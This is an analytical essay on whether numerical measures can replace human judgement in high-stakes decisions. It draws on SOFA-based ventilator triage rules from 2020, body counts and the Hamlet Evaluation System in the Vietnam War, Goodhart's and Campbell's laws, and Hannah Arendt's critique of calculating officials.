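# Whether calculable measures can substitute for human judgement in high-stakes decisions

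## What measures, calculation and judgement are

People who run armies, hospitals, courts and welfare offices often base decisions on numbers. An army counts enemy dead to find out whether it is winning, and a court consults a risk score before it releases a defendant. Critics have long argued that calculation replaces judgement in these institutions, and that they lose something as a result. The political theorist Hannah Arendt made this criticism in 1971 of officials who shaped American policy in Vietnam, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made it in 1976 of handing certain decisions to computers. Psychologists have gathered evidence that simple formulas often forecast better than experts do, which makes the criticism harder to sustain. The argument now also covers automated benefit decisions, software that recommends military targets, and language models, which are AI systems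 that answer questions and give reasons in ordinary language.

The dispute is about high-stakes decisions, meaning those where a mistake does severe harm that is hard to undo and that falls on someone other than the person deciding. A doctor who takes a patient off a breathing machine makes such a decision, because a mistake could kill the patient. A man who bets his house on a horse also risks something severe and hard to reverse, but his decision doesn't count because the loss is his own. People who decide for others don't suffer for their errors, so they have less reason to correct them, and they may not even hear of them.

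Hospitals faced decisions of this kind in the spring of 2020, when many in the United States feared running out of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot. States and hospitals wrote or revised "crisis standards of care", rules for allocating scarce equipment. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, report that the overwhelming majority used the same number, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. They also report only one case of ventilator rationing in New York City that spring, so most evidence about the rules comes from applying them afterwards to patients' records.

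### Measures, proxies and decision rules

A clinician or a computer calculates a SOFA score by giving each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points and adding them up. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means that more organs are failing, or failing more severely. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) lists the inputs: blood pressure, oxygen in the blood, platelet count, creatinine (which builds up when the kidneys fail), bilirubin (which builds up when the liver fails), and a bedside test of consciousness.

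SOFA is a *measure*, a number that a fixed procedure assigns to a thing. A measure becomes a *proxy* when people use it in place of something that matters more and is harder to measure. *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure* (1996) introduced SOFA as a way to describe organ failure, and *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* contrasts it with indices that doctors built mainly to predict death. SOFA became a proxy when crisis planners wanted to know who would survive, which they could not measure directly, and used present organ failure as a stand-in. This was reasonable, since organ failure kills people and many studies had linked the score to survival, but the score is not itself a measure of a patient's prospect of survival.

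*Calculation* means reaching a result from stated inputs by a procedure that leaves no choices to the person who carries it out. Two clerks with the same six subscores will get the same total. They may still disagree about which values to use, and someone has to settle that before the total can be calculated. On about half of the patient-days that Walsh and colleagues examined, the record lacked at least one subscore, and they followed the usual practice of counting a missing value as normal. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* notes that a patient's score also changes if one uses the worst reading of the day.

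To act on a total, a hospital needs a *decision rule*, which turns the measure into an action, and the rule needs at least one *threshold*, the value at which the action changes. Miller and colleagues compared three widely imitated systems. The Pennsylvania system gave highest priority to patients scoring below 6, the New York system to those below 8, and the Maryland system to those below 9. The lowest priority began at 12 in Pennsylvania and New York but at 15 in Maryland. The same patient, scored with the same arithmetic, could therefore get a different priority in different systems. On the score alone, a patient with a 6 would be in the highest-priority group in New York and Maryland but in the second group in Pennsylvania. A patient with a 13 would be in the lowest group in Pennsylvania and New York but in the second-lowest in Maryland.

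### Judgement and the things people mistake for it

*Judgement* means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it, and standing behind the decision. To stand behind a decision is to accept it as one's own, give reasons for it when asked, and take the blame if it was bad.

When Walsh and colleagues tried to program New York's rule, they found that it did not assign a group to patients who scored exactly 7 on the day doctors were considering a ventilator. More arithmetic would not have filled this small gap. The researchers chose to put such patients in the top group and recorded the choice where critics could find it.

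Judgement is distinct from intuition, expertise and discretion. An intuition is an answer that someone reaches without any steps they can notice, whereas judgement can be slow and fully argued. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to collapse has an intuition, perhaps a very good one, though a monitor might have settled the same question. Expertise is the skill that comes from long practice in a field. Experts spend much of their day applying rules they know by heart, while the law asks juries for judgement even though they have no expertise in crime. Discretion is a legal freedom to decide. An official can use it by tossing a coin, and one who has no discretion may still need judgement to see whether a rule covers a particular person.

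The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), the document behind the New York system, deliberately separates clinical expertise from the authority to decide. The attending physician examines the patient, but a triage officer or committee decides who gets the ventilator, using the data the physician sends and without any direct contact with the patient. The Task Force considered relying on physicians' clinical judgement alone but rejected it, along with lotteries and first-come-first-served as a main method, because such approaches are often subjective or fail to save the most lives.

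Much of that complaint seems to be about discretion without a common standard, where two doctors would decide the same case differently. It is not obviously a complaint about judgement itself, which the Task Force did not try to abolish. In its conclusion, the Task Force asks for individual decisions that consider all relevant clinical factors. A triage officer who followed that instruction and also applied the thresholds strictly would eventually face a case where the two conflict.

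### Kant's two kinds of judgement

Philosophers who write about judgement usually start from a distinction in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* gives his general definition of judgement as the faculty "for thinking the particular under the universal". The particular is a single case, and the universal is a concept, rule or law that might cover it. *Thinking the particular as contained under the universal* (2006) explains that, for Kant, people can do this in two ways. In *determining* judgement, they already have the rule and ask whether the case falls under it. In *reflective* judgement, they have only the case and must find a concept that fits it.

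New York's guidelines contain examples of both kinds of judgement. One criterion puts a patient last in line for a ventilator if he has a traumatic brain injury and does not move in response to pain. A doctor who checks a patient against that criterion is exercising determining judgement. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law also had to decide what to do about patients such as a woman who has lived for years in a nursing home on a ventilator. Her machine could be part of the common stock, which officials may move to whoever has the best chance, or something closer to a part of her body, and the word "ventilator" covers both. The Task Force decided to leave such patients alone unless they came to a hospital for acute treatment, and from then on to treat them like everyone else. Working that out was close to what Kant meant by reflection. Once the answer was written down, later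 cases needed only determining judgement, and perhaps a clerk could decide them.

It is tempting to equate determining judgement with calculation, so that computers get the first kind and people keep the second. That is too quick. The New York list ends with a catch-all, which excludes anyone with any other condition that brings immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. Here doctors have the concept and need only apply it. Yet Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, who turned several states' criteria into code, marked this one as impossible to operationalise. Calculation covers the part of determining judgement for which someone has managed to write down a complete procedure. (Kant had a general argument that rules cannot supply all the rules for their own use.)

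Kant assigned reflective judgement to the classification of nature, to beauty and to the purposes we see in living things, so applying it to practical decisions, such as those made in hospitals or ministries, extends his idea. Scholars also disagree about how reflective and determining judgement relate. *Subsuming ‘determining’ under ‘reflecting’* (2021) disputes what it describes as a mainstream reading, that all judgement ultimately aims at determination.

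### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that a score has replaced judgement can mean any of three things, some much more worrying than others.

In the mildest form of substitution, the measure *informs* the decision. A physician sees a patient's SOFA score climb from 6 to 10 over two days, considers this alongside the scans and the patient's wishes, and decides what to do. The score replaces some of her guesswork, but she may still act against it.

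A measure can also *settle* the decision. On a strict reading of New York's protocol, a person carries out every step, but patient data and, for ties, a random draw determine who gets a ventilator. Under this reading, the triage officer gives each patient a colour code. Red patients come first, yellow patients get a ventilator if any remain, and blue patients get none while there is a shortage. Doctors reassess everyone on a ventilator after 48 hours, after 120 hours, and every 48 hours after that, and a patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to someone with a better code. If two adults rank equally, the officer draws lots.

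In the most serious case, people *redefine* the aim of the decision in terms of the measure. The aim was to save the most lives. Suppose that after some weeks under the protocol, the staff come to understand "most likely to survive" as "lowest score". They can then no longer say that they followed the rule and got it wrong, because to them getting it right now means following the rule.

Walsh and colleagues show how far the rule can diverge from its aim. Using the records of 674 patients who were on ventilators in one New York hospital system at the height of the 2020 surge, they simulated a ventilator shortage under the protocol 10,000 times. On average, the rule took or withheld a ventilator from about 164 patients. In reality, all of these patients had been ventilated, and 44.4% had survived. Of the new patients who received the freed ventilators in the simulation, 34.8% had survived.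 The difference narrowly misses statistical significance (P = .06) and comes from a single hospital system with patchy data, so it does not prove that the rule would have caused more deaths, but it also does not support the assumption that the rule would have saved lives.

Nearly half of the patients who lost a ventilator had been on it for a week or more and had either a middling score or a low one that had stopped improving. About 61% of that group survived. The Task Force had written its rule for influenza, but half of these patients, most of whom had COVID-19, needed a ventilator for 12 days or longer. When the researchers subdivided the blue group by each patient's score on the day, the share of would-be survivors among those who lost a ventilator fell to 25.3%. This suggests that the problem was at least partly in the decision rule, since the revised rule did much better with the same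 measure.

Miller and colleagues found a fault in the measure itself. Among some 95,000 intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015, Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score. In New York's top group, 4.0% of Black patients and 5.1% of White patients died. The score's kidney points seem to account for some of this difference, because Black patients tend to have higher creatinine for the same kidney function. However, the study could not establish the cause, and none of its patients had COVID-19. The study could find this difference only because "equal score" does not mean "equal chance" by definition.

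These researchers still judged the score by who lived, so none of this shows that it had redefined anyone's aim in 2020. But they could judge it that way only because hospitals had not applied the rule. When a patient dies after losing a ventilator, there is no record of whether he would have recovered with it. If New York had actually rationed ventilators, the 44.4% would have been among the dead, and the figures would have seemed to support the rule. A decision that is hard to reverse can also destroy the evidence that it was wrong, which makes it easier for a measure to replace the aim.

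The Task Force deliberately chose to count survival of the present illness and ignore how many years a patient might live afterwards. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that planners in the United States widely rejected the alternative goal of saving the most years of life. One can disagree with that choice, but people made it openly and gave reasons for it, rather than deriving it from a score.

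### Three questions that people run together

People debating whether calculation can replace judgement often mix up three questions: whether calculation predicts better than people do, whether it can settle what ought to be done, and whether an institution may give it the authority to decide. Answering one does not answer the others.

How well age predicts death is a separate question from whether it should guide decisions about patients. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports on 2,648 adults with COVID-19 in a health system in the north-eastern United States. The authors scored each predictor by how often it ranks a patient who died as being at higher risk than one who lived, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Age scored 0.795, significantly better than SOFA. If prediction were all that mattered, there would have been a strong reason to rank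 those patients by age. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law had considered using age as a criterion and rejected it, chiefly because it discriminates against the elderly. It did allow youth to break a tie between a child and an adult with equal chances, citing a strong public preference for saving children. More accurate forecasts would not show whether either choice was right.

The same goes for more elaborate calculations. In 2026 Walsh and colleagues built a platform for comparing eight ways of allocating ventilators on the same patients, including a plain lottery and first-come-first-served. It can estimate how many people each method would save. People who favour the lottery because it gives every patient an equal chance could accept all of these estimates and still favour it.

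The lottery also shows that the authority to decide is separate from the ability to predict. It predicts nothing, yet New York's guidelines allow it to be used to choose between adults with equal prospects, on the grounds that no evidence-based clinical factors remain to consider. A hospital might also agree that a score predicts death better than its doctors do, and that saving the most lives is the right aim, but still want a named person to answer for each decision.

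New York's planners wanted a person in that position but sought to limit what he would have to answer for. They asked the legislature to protect health workers from civil and criminal liability in a pandemic. They also proposed limiting individual appeals to procedural or technical faults. A family could then object that the triage officer had overlooked one of the criteria, but not that the criteria, correctly applied, had given the wrong answer about a patient.

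## How measures replaced aims in the Vietnam War

From 1965 to 1973, the American armed forces in Vietnam fought for the government of South Vietnam against the army of communist North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, insurgents who lived among the South's villagers. They used more numerical indicators than any army before them. Because they followed these indicators for years, their experience can help show how scores affect an institution's aims over time. New York's hospitals can't show this, because they barely rationed ventilators in 2020.

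### Why the war ran on indicators

The United States wanted South Vietnam to be a stable noncommunist state that could survive without a large American force, but it had no obvious way to tell whether this was happening. In a conventional war, a commander can judge progress from a map by how the front moves. The war in South Vietnam had no front, the United States did not plan to conquer the North, and its ally already officially held the contested territory.

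Military planners filled the gap with a theory. If the Viet Cong lost people to death and defection faster than they recruited them, and this continued as the Americans went home, the insurgency would eventually die out. Planners called the moment when losses overtook recruitment the crossover point, and anyone who accepted the theory had a good reason to count the dead.

They also had a Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, who believed in counting. McNamara, in office from 1961 to 1968, had used operations research, the mathematical study of how to run large organisations, at the Ford Motor Company. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes how he brought in analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and set up data systems to follow the war. Clerks punched reports from the field into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington.

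Each service favoured different figures. The Army tracked the enemy body count, the ratio of American to enemy deaths, the number of days its battalions spent on operations, and the ammunition they used. The Air Force counted flights and tons of bombs, while the Marines tracked their work in the villages, such as development aid. Several of these figures measured effort rather than results, so an artillery battery could raise the ammunition figure by firing into an empty forest.

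### The body count

The body count was a proxy for progress towards the crossover point, which was a proxy for the survival of South Vietnam. Either proxy could fail, because the North could send replacements for the dead, and villagers could go on rejecting the government after the local insurgents were gone.

The body count was also an unreliable measure of enemy deaths. Soldiers often could not tell Viet Cong fighters from farmers, so the count included civilians. In Operation Speedy Express, a campaign in the Mekong Delta, the Army reported more than 10,000 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons. An Army inspector general later estimated civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000.

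Senior officers nevertheless treated the body count as a target and judged their subordinates by it. Douglas Kinnard, an Army officer who served two tours in Vietnam, overheard a general discussing the count with a colonel commanding a brigade. According to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), the colonel explained that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and the general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," a clear threat to replace him.

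In 1974 Kinnard, by then a professor of political science, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and promised them anonymity. He published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*. Frank Jones, in *Post-War Truth Telling*, reports that 64% of the generals, or about 110, completed the questionnaire. Of these, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio a misleading device for estimating progress. (Kinnard later told a newspaper that the 61% had said "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than his book's wording.) History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that many commanders had made false reports to avoid losing their commands.

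More than a third of the generals did not reply, and those who were bitter about the war may have been more willing to answer. The survey also recorded what generals believed about the counts, so it cannot be used to work out how much the counts were inflated. Still, these men had commanded the units that produced the figures and had little to gain by admitting that the figures were false.

The same survey suggests why the body count became so important even though so many distrusted it. Jones reports that 68% of the generals thought the war's objectives had been either "rather fuzzy" or less clear than they might have been. An officer who is unsure of his objective can still know how many bodies his superior wants. Philip Caputo, who served as a Marine officer, recalled in his memoir *A Rumor of War* that victory in his unit had come to mean a high body count and defeat a low kill ratio.

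Many of his superiors had not made that mistake. HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care. Leaders can evidently run an institution by a measure that many of them don't believe in, as long as each expects to be judged by it.

### Cheating and chance

Two writers described this kind of failure in general terms in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed that statistical relationships tended to break down when the authorities used them to control the economy. People now apply *Goodhart's law* to any measure that stops reflecting what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim. Under *Campbell's law*, the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure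 there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

Campbell's second point is important here because an officer who invents twenty dead insurgents only falsifies the record, while one who goes out to find twenty more bodies may kill people who would otherwise have lived. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. Dell and Querubin, who cite the report, also cite a study by Acemoglu and colleagues which found that similar incentives in Colombia led to civilian deaths. One of Kinnard's generals shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

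A measure can also mislead when everyone reports honestly. Suppose that headquarters scores every district for progress and that the average score is 50. Each score consists of the district's true progress plus noise, which comes from hasty visits, missing reports and luck. Suppose also that noise and true progress are independent, follow bell curves, and vary equally from district to district. Now one district scores 70. It probably got there partly by making progress and partly by being lucky with the noise, and since the two vary equally, the best guess is that each contributed half of the lead. Its true progress is therefore expected to be 60, or 10 points above average instead of 20. In general,

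expected true lead = measured lead × (variance of true progress) ÷ (variance of true progress + variance of noise).

If the variance of the noise were three times that of true progress, the expected lead would be only 5 points. This *selection error* arises because headquarters picked the district for its high score, and high scores tend to contain favourable noise.

Cheating, or *gaming*, can inflate the score further. Suppose the district's commander had added 10 points to an honest score of 60. The reported lead of 20 points would then include 10 points of padding, about 5 of luck and about 5 of real progress.

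Luck and padding need different remedies. If headquarters knows how noisy its scores are, it can discount every lead by the same fraction, or measure again and see which districts fall back. Neither remedy works well against padding, because a commander who padded one report can pad the next, and he has more reason to as his career depends more on the score. Even if headquarters dismissed every cheat, it would still promote some officers for their luck and, with body counts, those who honestly held the loosest idea of who counted as an enemy.

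### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Because body counts could not show who controlled the countryside, the United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967. It graded hamlets, the small settlements that made up a village, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). At first, an American adviser in each district assigned the grades based on his own impression. Two studies in 1968 found that these impressions did not always match conditions on the ground, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design an objective version, which replaced the advisers' assessments with calculation.

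Under the revised system, which started in July 1969, advisers and their subordinates worked with South Vietnamese officials to answer 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly. They visited hamlets and interviewed residents. The questions included whether armed Viet Cong were present, whether the village had an active guerrilla squad, whether the government collected taxes, and whether children could attend a primary school.

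Dell and Querubin reconstructed how the computer processed the answers. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, it first treated all five grades as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to revise the probabilities one answer at a time. Each answer shifted probability toward the grades in which that answer was expected to be more common. If attacks are rare in A hamlets and common in D hamlets, for example, a reported attack makes A less likely and D more likely.

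The computer then turned these probabilities into a single score. An A was worth 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E. Suppose the answers gave a hamlet a 50% chance of being an A, 45% of being a B and 5% of being a C. Its score would be (5 × 0.50) + (4 × 0.45) + (3 × 0.05) = 4.45, which the computer rounded to 4, a B. With chances of 56%, 40% and 4%, the score would be 4.52, which rounds to 5, an A.

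Finally, the computer combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until only one was left. When it combined two, it took the average and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 became a 4. If only two submodels had determined the grade, a hamlet with unrounded scores of 4.7 and 4.49 would have received a B, while one with 4.7 and 4.5 would have received an A.

For one submodel, the system's designers got the probabilities by surveying officers in the field, whom they told had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers disagreed widely. The designers threw out any answer more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. The objective grade therefore still rested on officers' opinions, but these were now opinions about hamlets in general, from men who might never have seen the hamlet being graded. A planner who read the grade could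 not tell how much those men had disagreed.

A single letter grade also hid what kind of trouble a hamlet was in. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95% of what the system's items had in common. A hamlet could be safe but poor, or prosperous but full of insurgents. The computer calculated separate military, political and economic scores, but it reported only the overall grade for individual hamlets.

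### What the rounding revealed

Air Force planners used hamlets' grades when they chose where to bomb. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of them in advance to fill a quota. Before 1968 planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning a flight, but the military cut this procedure down as the air war grew. The hamlet's grade was one of several considerations, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

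Dell and Querubin used the rounding of hamlet scores as something close to a randomised experiment on the effects of the bombing. Two hamlets with unrounded scores of 4.49 and 4.51 would be almost identical on the ground, yet one could get a worse grade than the other. If planners then bombed hamlets just below the rounding threshold more often than those just above it, the grade was the likely reason, and any later difference between the two groups was probably due to the bombing.

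The wartime computers had not saved the unrounded scores, so the economists had to recalculate them. They found the tables of probabilities among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington, and the answers on computer tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. They compared about 12,000 hamlets, each when its score first came near a threshold. Advisers in the field could hardly have manipulated which side of a threshold a hamlet fell on, because the probabilities were secret and calculating the scores required a mainframe.

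For hamlets, falling just below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, against an average of 28%. The 1969 trial serves as a check because the computer calculated the grades that year but planners did not receive them. Hamlets just below the threshold then suffered no more strikes than those just above it.

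The bombing appears to have helped the insurgents. The economists estimate that going from no strikes to the average level raised the probability of an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village by 27 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 38%. They also estimate that it made an insurgent attack 9 points more likely and tax collection by the local government 25 points less likely. Because a bombed hamlet became less secure, its next grade tended to be lower, which made further bombing more likely.

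These estimates are imprecise. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of about 5 to 49 points for the guerrilla squads. The method also applies only to hamlets where the grade changed the decision to bomb. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade. About four-fifths of the observations lie near the two highest thresholds, so there is little evidence about the most dangerous hamlets. Much of the evidence on outcomes comes from the same questionnaires as the grades, and advisers might have slanted their answers to justify the bombing. However, troop records and opinion surveys of villagers show effects in the same direction, so biased reporting probably doesn't explain the whole result.

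In this episode the grade worked as its designers intended, falling when security worsened. The mistake was to assume that a low grade called for bombing, and the grades alone could not correct that assumption. A planner who saw a bombed hamlet slip from B to C could conclude that he had not bombed it enough. To discover his error, he would have needed to compare it with similar hamlets that had not been bombed. Robert Komer, who had directed the pacification programme, wrote in 1970 that the war was the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory".

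### The McNamara fallacy

In 1971 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich named this habit the *McNamara fallacy* in a speech to marketing executives called *The New Odds*. He described four steps. People begin by measuring whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went. They then disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary value. Next they presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important, which he called blindness, and finally they say that it doesn't exist, which he called suicide.

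According to one story, McNamara was drawing up a list of indicators in 1962 when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general with long experience in the region, told him he had left out an "x-factor". McNamara wrote it down and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased it because he could not measure it.

Vietnamese opinion could be measured, at least roughly. In March 1970, two years after McNamara had left office, Vietnamese interviewers began a monthly survey. They visited six randomly selected hamlets in each province and asked fifteen people in each hamlet about the government, the war and their own safety. Yankelovich's account seems right about the second step but less convincing about the last two. Officials kept adding measures of what they had neglected, and they did not always trust the ones they had. According to Hunt's *New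 Directions*, the Nixon White House thought the Hamlet Evaluation System produced vague and ambiguous findings.

### Were the measures bad, or was measuring?

A defender of McNamara's methods could say that this history shows the need for better numbers. The body count was a poor measure, and commanders made it worse by rewarding high counts. A good measure, honestly collected, might have shown that the strategy was failing, whereas unaided judgement had produced that strategy.

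Strong evidence for this view comes from inside the Pentagon. McNamara's Systems Analysis office, where the quantifiers worked, published a monthly report on the war, which Thayer (1975) later collected in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. An article of May 1967 examined the strategy of attrition, by which American headquarters in Saigon hoped to reach the crossover point. The analysts asked who decided when the fighting took place. If the enemy did, he could limit his losses by fighting less, and the Americans could not force attrition on him.

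They classified 56 firefights from 1966, all involving at least a platoon, using detailed narratives compiled by two military writers. In 37 of them, the enemy attacked an American landing zone, assaulted a defended position, or ambushed or surrounded a moving unit. In another 7, the Americans advanced on a dug-in enemy whose strength or position surprised them. The Americans therefore began at a disadvantage in 44 of the 56 fights. The Americans ambushed the enemy in 5 fights and attacked a fortified position that they knew reasonably well in only 3.

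The analysts then examined commanders' reports on 77 operations. They could tell which side had taken the initiative for 3,215 enemy casualties, and 62% of these came from actions where the enemy had sought contact. The reports were too vague to explain most of the casualties, which weakens this finding, but a separate Army study of different battles found that the enemy had started the fight 88% of the time. The office concluded that attrition could not succeed unless American tactics changed.

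It returned to the subject in September 1968 with a different method. If the Americans controlled the pace of the war, deaths on both sides should have risen when they and their allies mounted more operations. The analysts found little or no such relationship, and deaths instead rose and fell with the number of enemy attacks. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because attacks cause deaths whichever side controls the overall pace of the war, but it agreed with the study of firefights. The analysts added that at the loss rates of early 1968 the enemy had enough manpower to keep fighting for at least three more years.

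These figures contradicted the judgement of the command in Saigon and were much closer to the truth than its briefings. They did support some officers' views. The 1967 article begins with a remark, which it attributes to many senior officers, that the enemy faded into the jungle when he faced superior forces. The analysts also relied on their own judgement, because someone had to read each narrative and decide whether a group of stragglers had been a lure. The numbers made these officers' observations hard to dismiss and gave other people a way to check the conclusion.

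The objection is right that measuring was not in itself the fault, but wrong if it assumes that a measure's quality doesn't depend on how it is used. A measure may stay reliable only as long as nobody has much to gain from it. No colonel's promotion depended on the share of firefights he started, which is partly why the analysts could trust the narratives. If headquarters had made that share a target, officers would soon have learned to describe an ambush as a successful advance to contact.

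A force's choice of measures is also hard to separate from its view of how to fight the war. Dell and Querubin compared neighbouring hamlets on either side of the boundary between Army and Marine regions. On the Marine side, the Viet Cong attacked less, and residents thought better of the Americans and of their own government. The Marines counted different things from the Army, but they also stationed small units in the villages and relied less on heavy firepower. The comparison therefore cannot show that better measures would have improved the Army's results without a change of strategy.

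Better numbers also help only if someone acts on them. The Systems Analysis office sent about 350 copies of its report each month to readers including the headquarters in Saigon, the State Department and the White House staff. The office was still arguing that attrition could not work sixteen months after it first explained why. Hannah Arendt, reading the Pentagon's secret history of the war in 1971, asked how officials with access to so many facts could have taken so little notice of them.

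## Arendt on officials who calculated instead of judging

The secret history was a 47-volume study that McNamara had commissioned to find out what had gone wrong. Daniel Ellsberg, who helped write it, leaked it to *The New York Times*, which began printing extracts in June 1971, and it became known as the Pentagon Papers. Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany and made her name with a book on totalitarian rule, responded that November with the essay *Lying in Politics* in *The New York Review of Books*. She opposed the war, and a contributor to Public Seminar's *Reading Hannah Arendt's Crises of the Republic in the Age of Trump* (2018) agrees with her biographer that she wrote the essay in a defiant mood.

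Arendt was puzzled that the intelligence agencies had told decision makers the truth and it had made no difference. This puzzled her more than the government's lies to the public, which most readers thought were the main issue. In 1961 the agencies estimated that 80 to 90 percent of about 17,000 Viet Cong had joined locally, and found little evidence that they relied on outside supplies. The United States later bombed North Vietnam, partly on the theory that a revolution dies out once it loses outside support. In 1964 President Johnson asked whether the rest of Southeast Asia would fall if North Vietnam gained control of Laos and South Vietnam, as the "domino theory" predicted. The CIA replied that probably no country would fall quickly, except possibly Cambodia, but even officials who didn't believe the theory kept basing their reasoning on it.

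Arendt had read only the documents that the newspaper selected, so she may have thought too well of the agencies. But the CIA's own history of the period, though hardly a neutral source, also describes the agency's assessments as more sceptical than the policymakers' views.

She called this condition *defactualisation*, which means losing hold of known facts because a theory, image or calculation has replaced them. It differs from lying because a liar has to keep the truth in mind to hide it.

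### How a calculation can displace a fact

Arendt's main example was a group of officials whom Neil Sheehan, the reporter who received the leaked Pentagon Papers, had called "problem-solvers". They came to Washington from universities and research institutes. Some brought game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and systems analysis, which compares the costs and effects of different ways to reach a goal. Arendt respected their intelligence and integrity, since several had helped write the Pentagon Papers, but she objected to how they thought.

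In Arendt's account, the officials began by turning qualities into quantities so that they could calculate a policy's outcome. They then treated a plan to move villagers off their land as a set of costs, risks and returns. She thought men trained to think this way could easily remain unaware of the misery their solutions would cause.

The officials then trusted their results as people trust mathematics, where two and two must make four. But facts about the war could have been otherwise. The Viet Cong could have recruited most of their men in the North, and someone had to go and find out that they hadn't. Arendt believed that people who love theory dislike facts because facts seem accidental to them, while the results of calculation seem necessary.

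Arendt concluded that the problem-solvers "did not judge, they calculated". When their calculations conflicted with the facts, they disregarded the facts, and they remained confident even though the outcomes they calculated kept failing to occur. Arendt thought they could continue for years because the government's goals were almost entirely psychological, such as convincing the world of American strength.

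Arendt gave the example of a memo that offers three options, A, B and C. A and C are opposite extremes that nobody wants, so the reader settles on B. If A is immediate withdrawal and C is an invasion of the North, then B, perhaps a limited bombing campaign, will seem moderate whatever its merits. The reader has followed a kind of logic, but the choice depended on whoever wrote the list, and the reader no longer considers the many possibilities left off it.

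The step from arithmetic to certainty is the weakest part of this argument. A competent analyst knows that a sum is only as reliable as its inputs. Arendt needed to show that these officials forgot this, and her evidence was mostly the style of their memos. In 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, divided American aims in Vietnam into 70% avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% giving the South Vietnamese a better and freer life. No procedure produced these figures, and a colleague with the same files might have written 50, 30 and 20. McNaughton had put numbers on an opinion, whereas a clerk calculating a SOFA score follows set rules. Arendt herself found his list refreshingly honest.

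Her charge is still plausible for numbers like these, because a reader may suppose that someone worked them out. But they show how an official presented his view, which may not be how he reached it. *Pentagon Papers Part IV B 1*, on decisions in 1961, traces one proposal through three drafts. The first called for more South Vietnamese troops, to stop infiltration from the North, and the second for American troops, to reassure the South politically. The final draft called for both but gave a new reason for each. The study concludes that the reasons in widely circulated papers "do not reliably indicate why" officials made their recommendations. Some of the problem-solvers may have judged first, well or badly, and added the percentages afterwards.

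### Odds of eighty to twenty

Arendt's most precise objection was to how officials used odds. She quoted one document's estimate that the result of a certain action was "less likely to be a general war than more likely". A general war meant a war between the great powers, very possibly with nuclear weapons. She answered that a government would not be entitled to act even if the odds were eighty to twenty against such a war, because of the "enormity and incalculable quality of the risk".

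The enormity of the risk is something that decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, already takes into account. It multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results, which gives the *expected value* of the action. Suppose that success is worth 10 units and has a probability of 0.8, while a general war would cost 1,000 units and has a probability of 0.2. Then

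expected value = (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 1,000) = 8 − 200 = −192.

The action will probably succeed but is still a terrible choice. With these stakes, it would be worth taking only if the probability of war were below about 1%. An official who considered the odds but ignored the stakes would be making an error that decision theory is meant to prevent.

Arendt also compared the statesman with a gambler, who should ask what a gain or loss would mean in his daily life. If losing would ruin him and winning would bring only pleasant extras, he should not rely on percentages. Decision theorists have agreed with this since 1738, when the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by how much it improves a person's condition. A man with $100,000 who takes a bet with an 80% chance of winning $50,000 and a 20% chance of losing $99,000 would gain $20,200 on average. But on Bernoulli's scale,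 where each doubling of wealth counts equally, he should refuse the bet because taking it is as bad as having his wealth cut to about $55,000 for certain.

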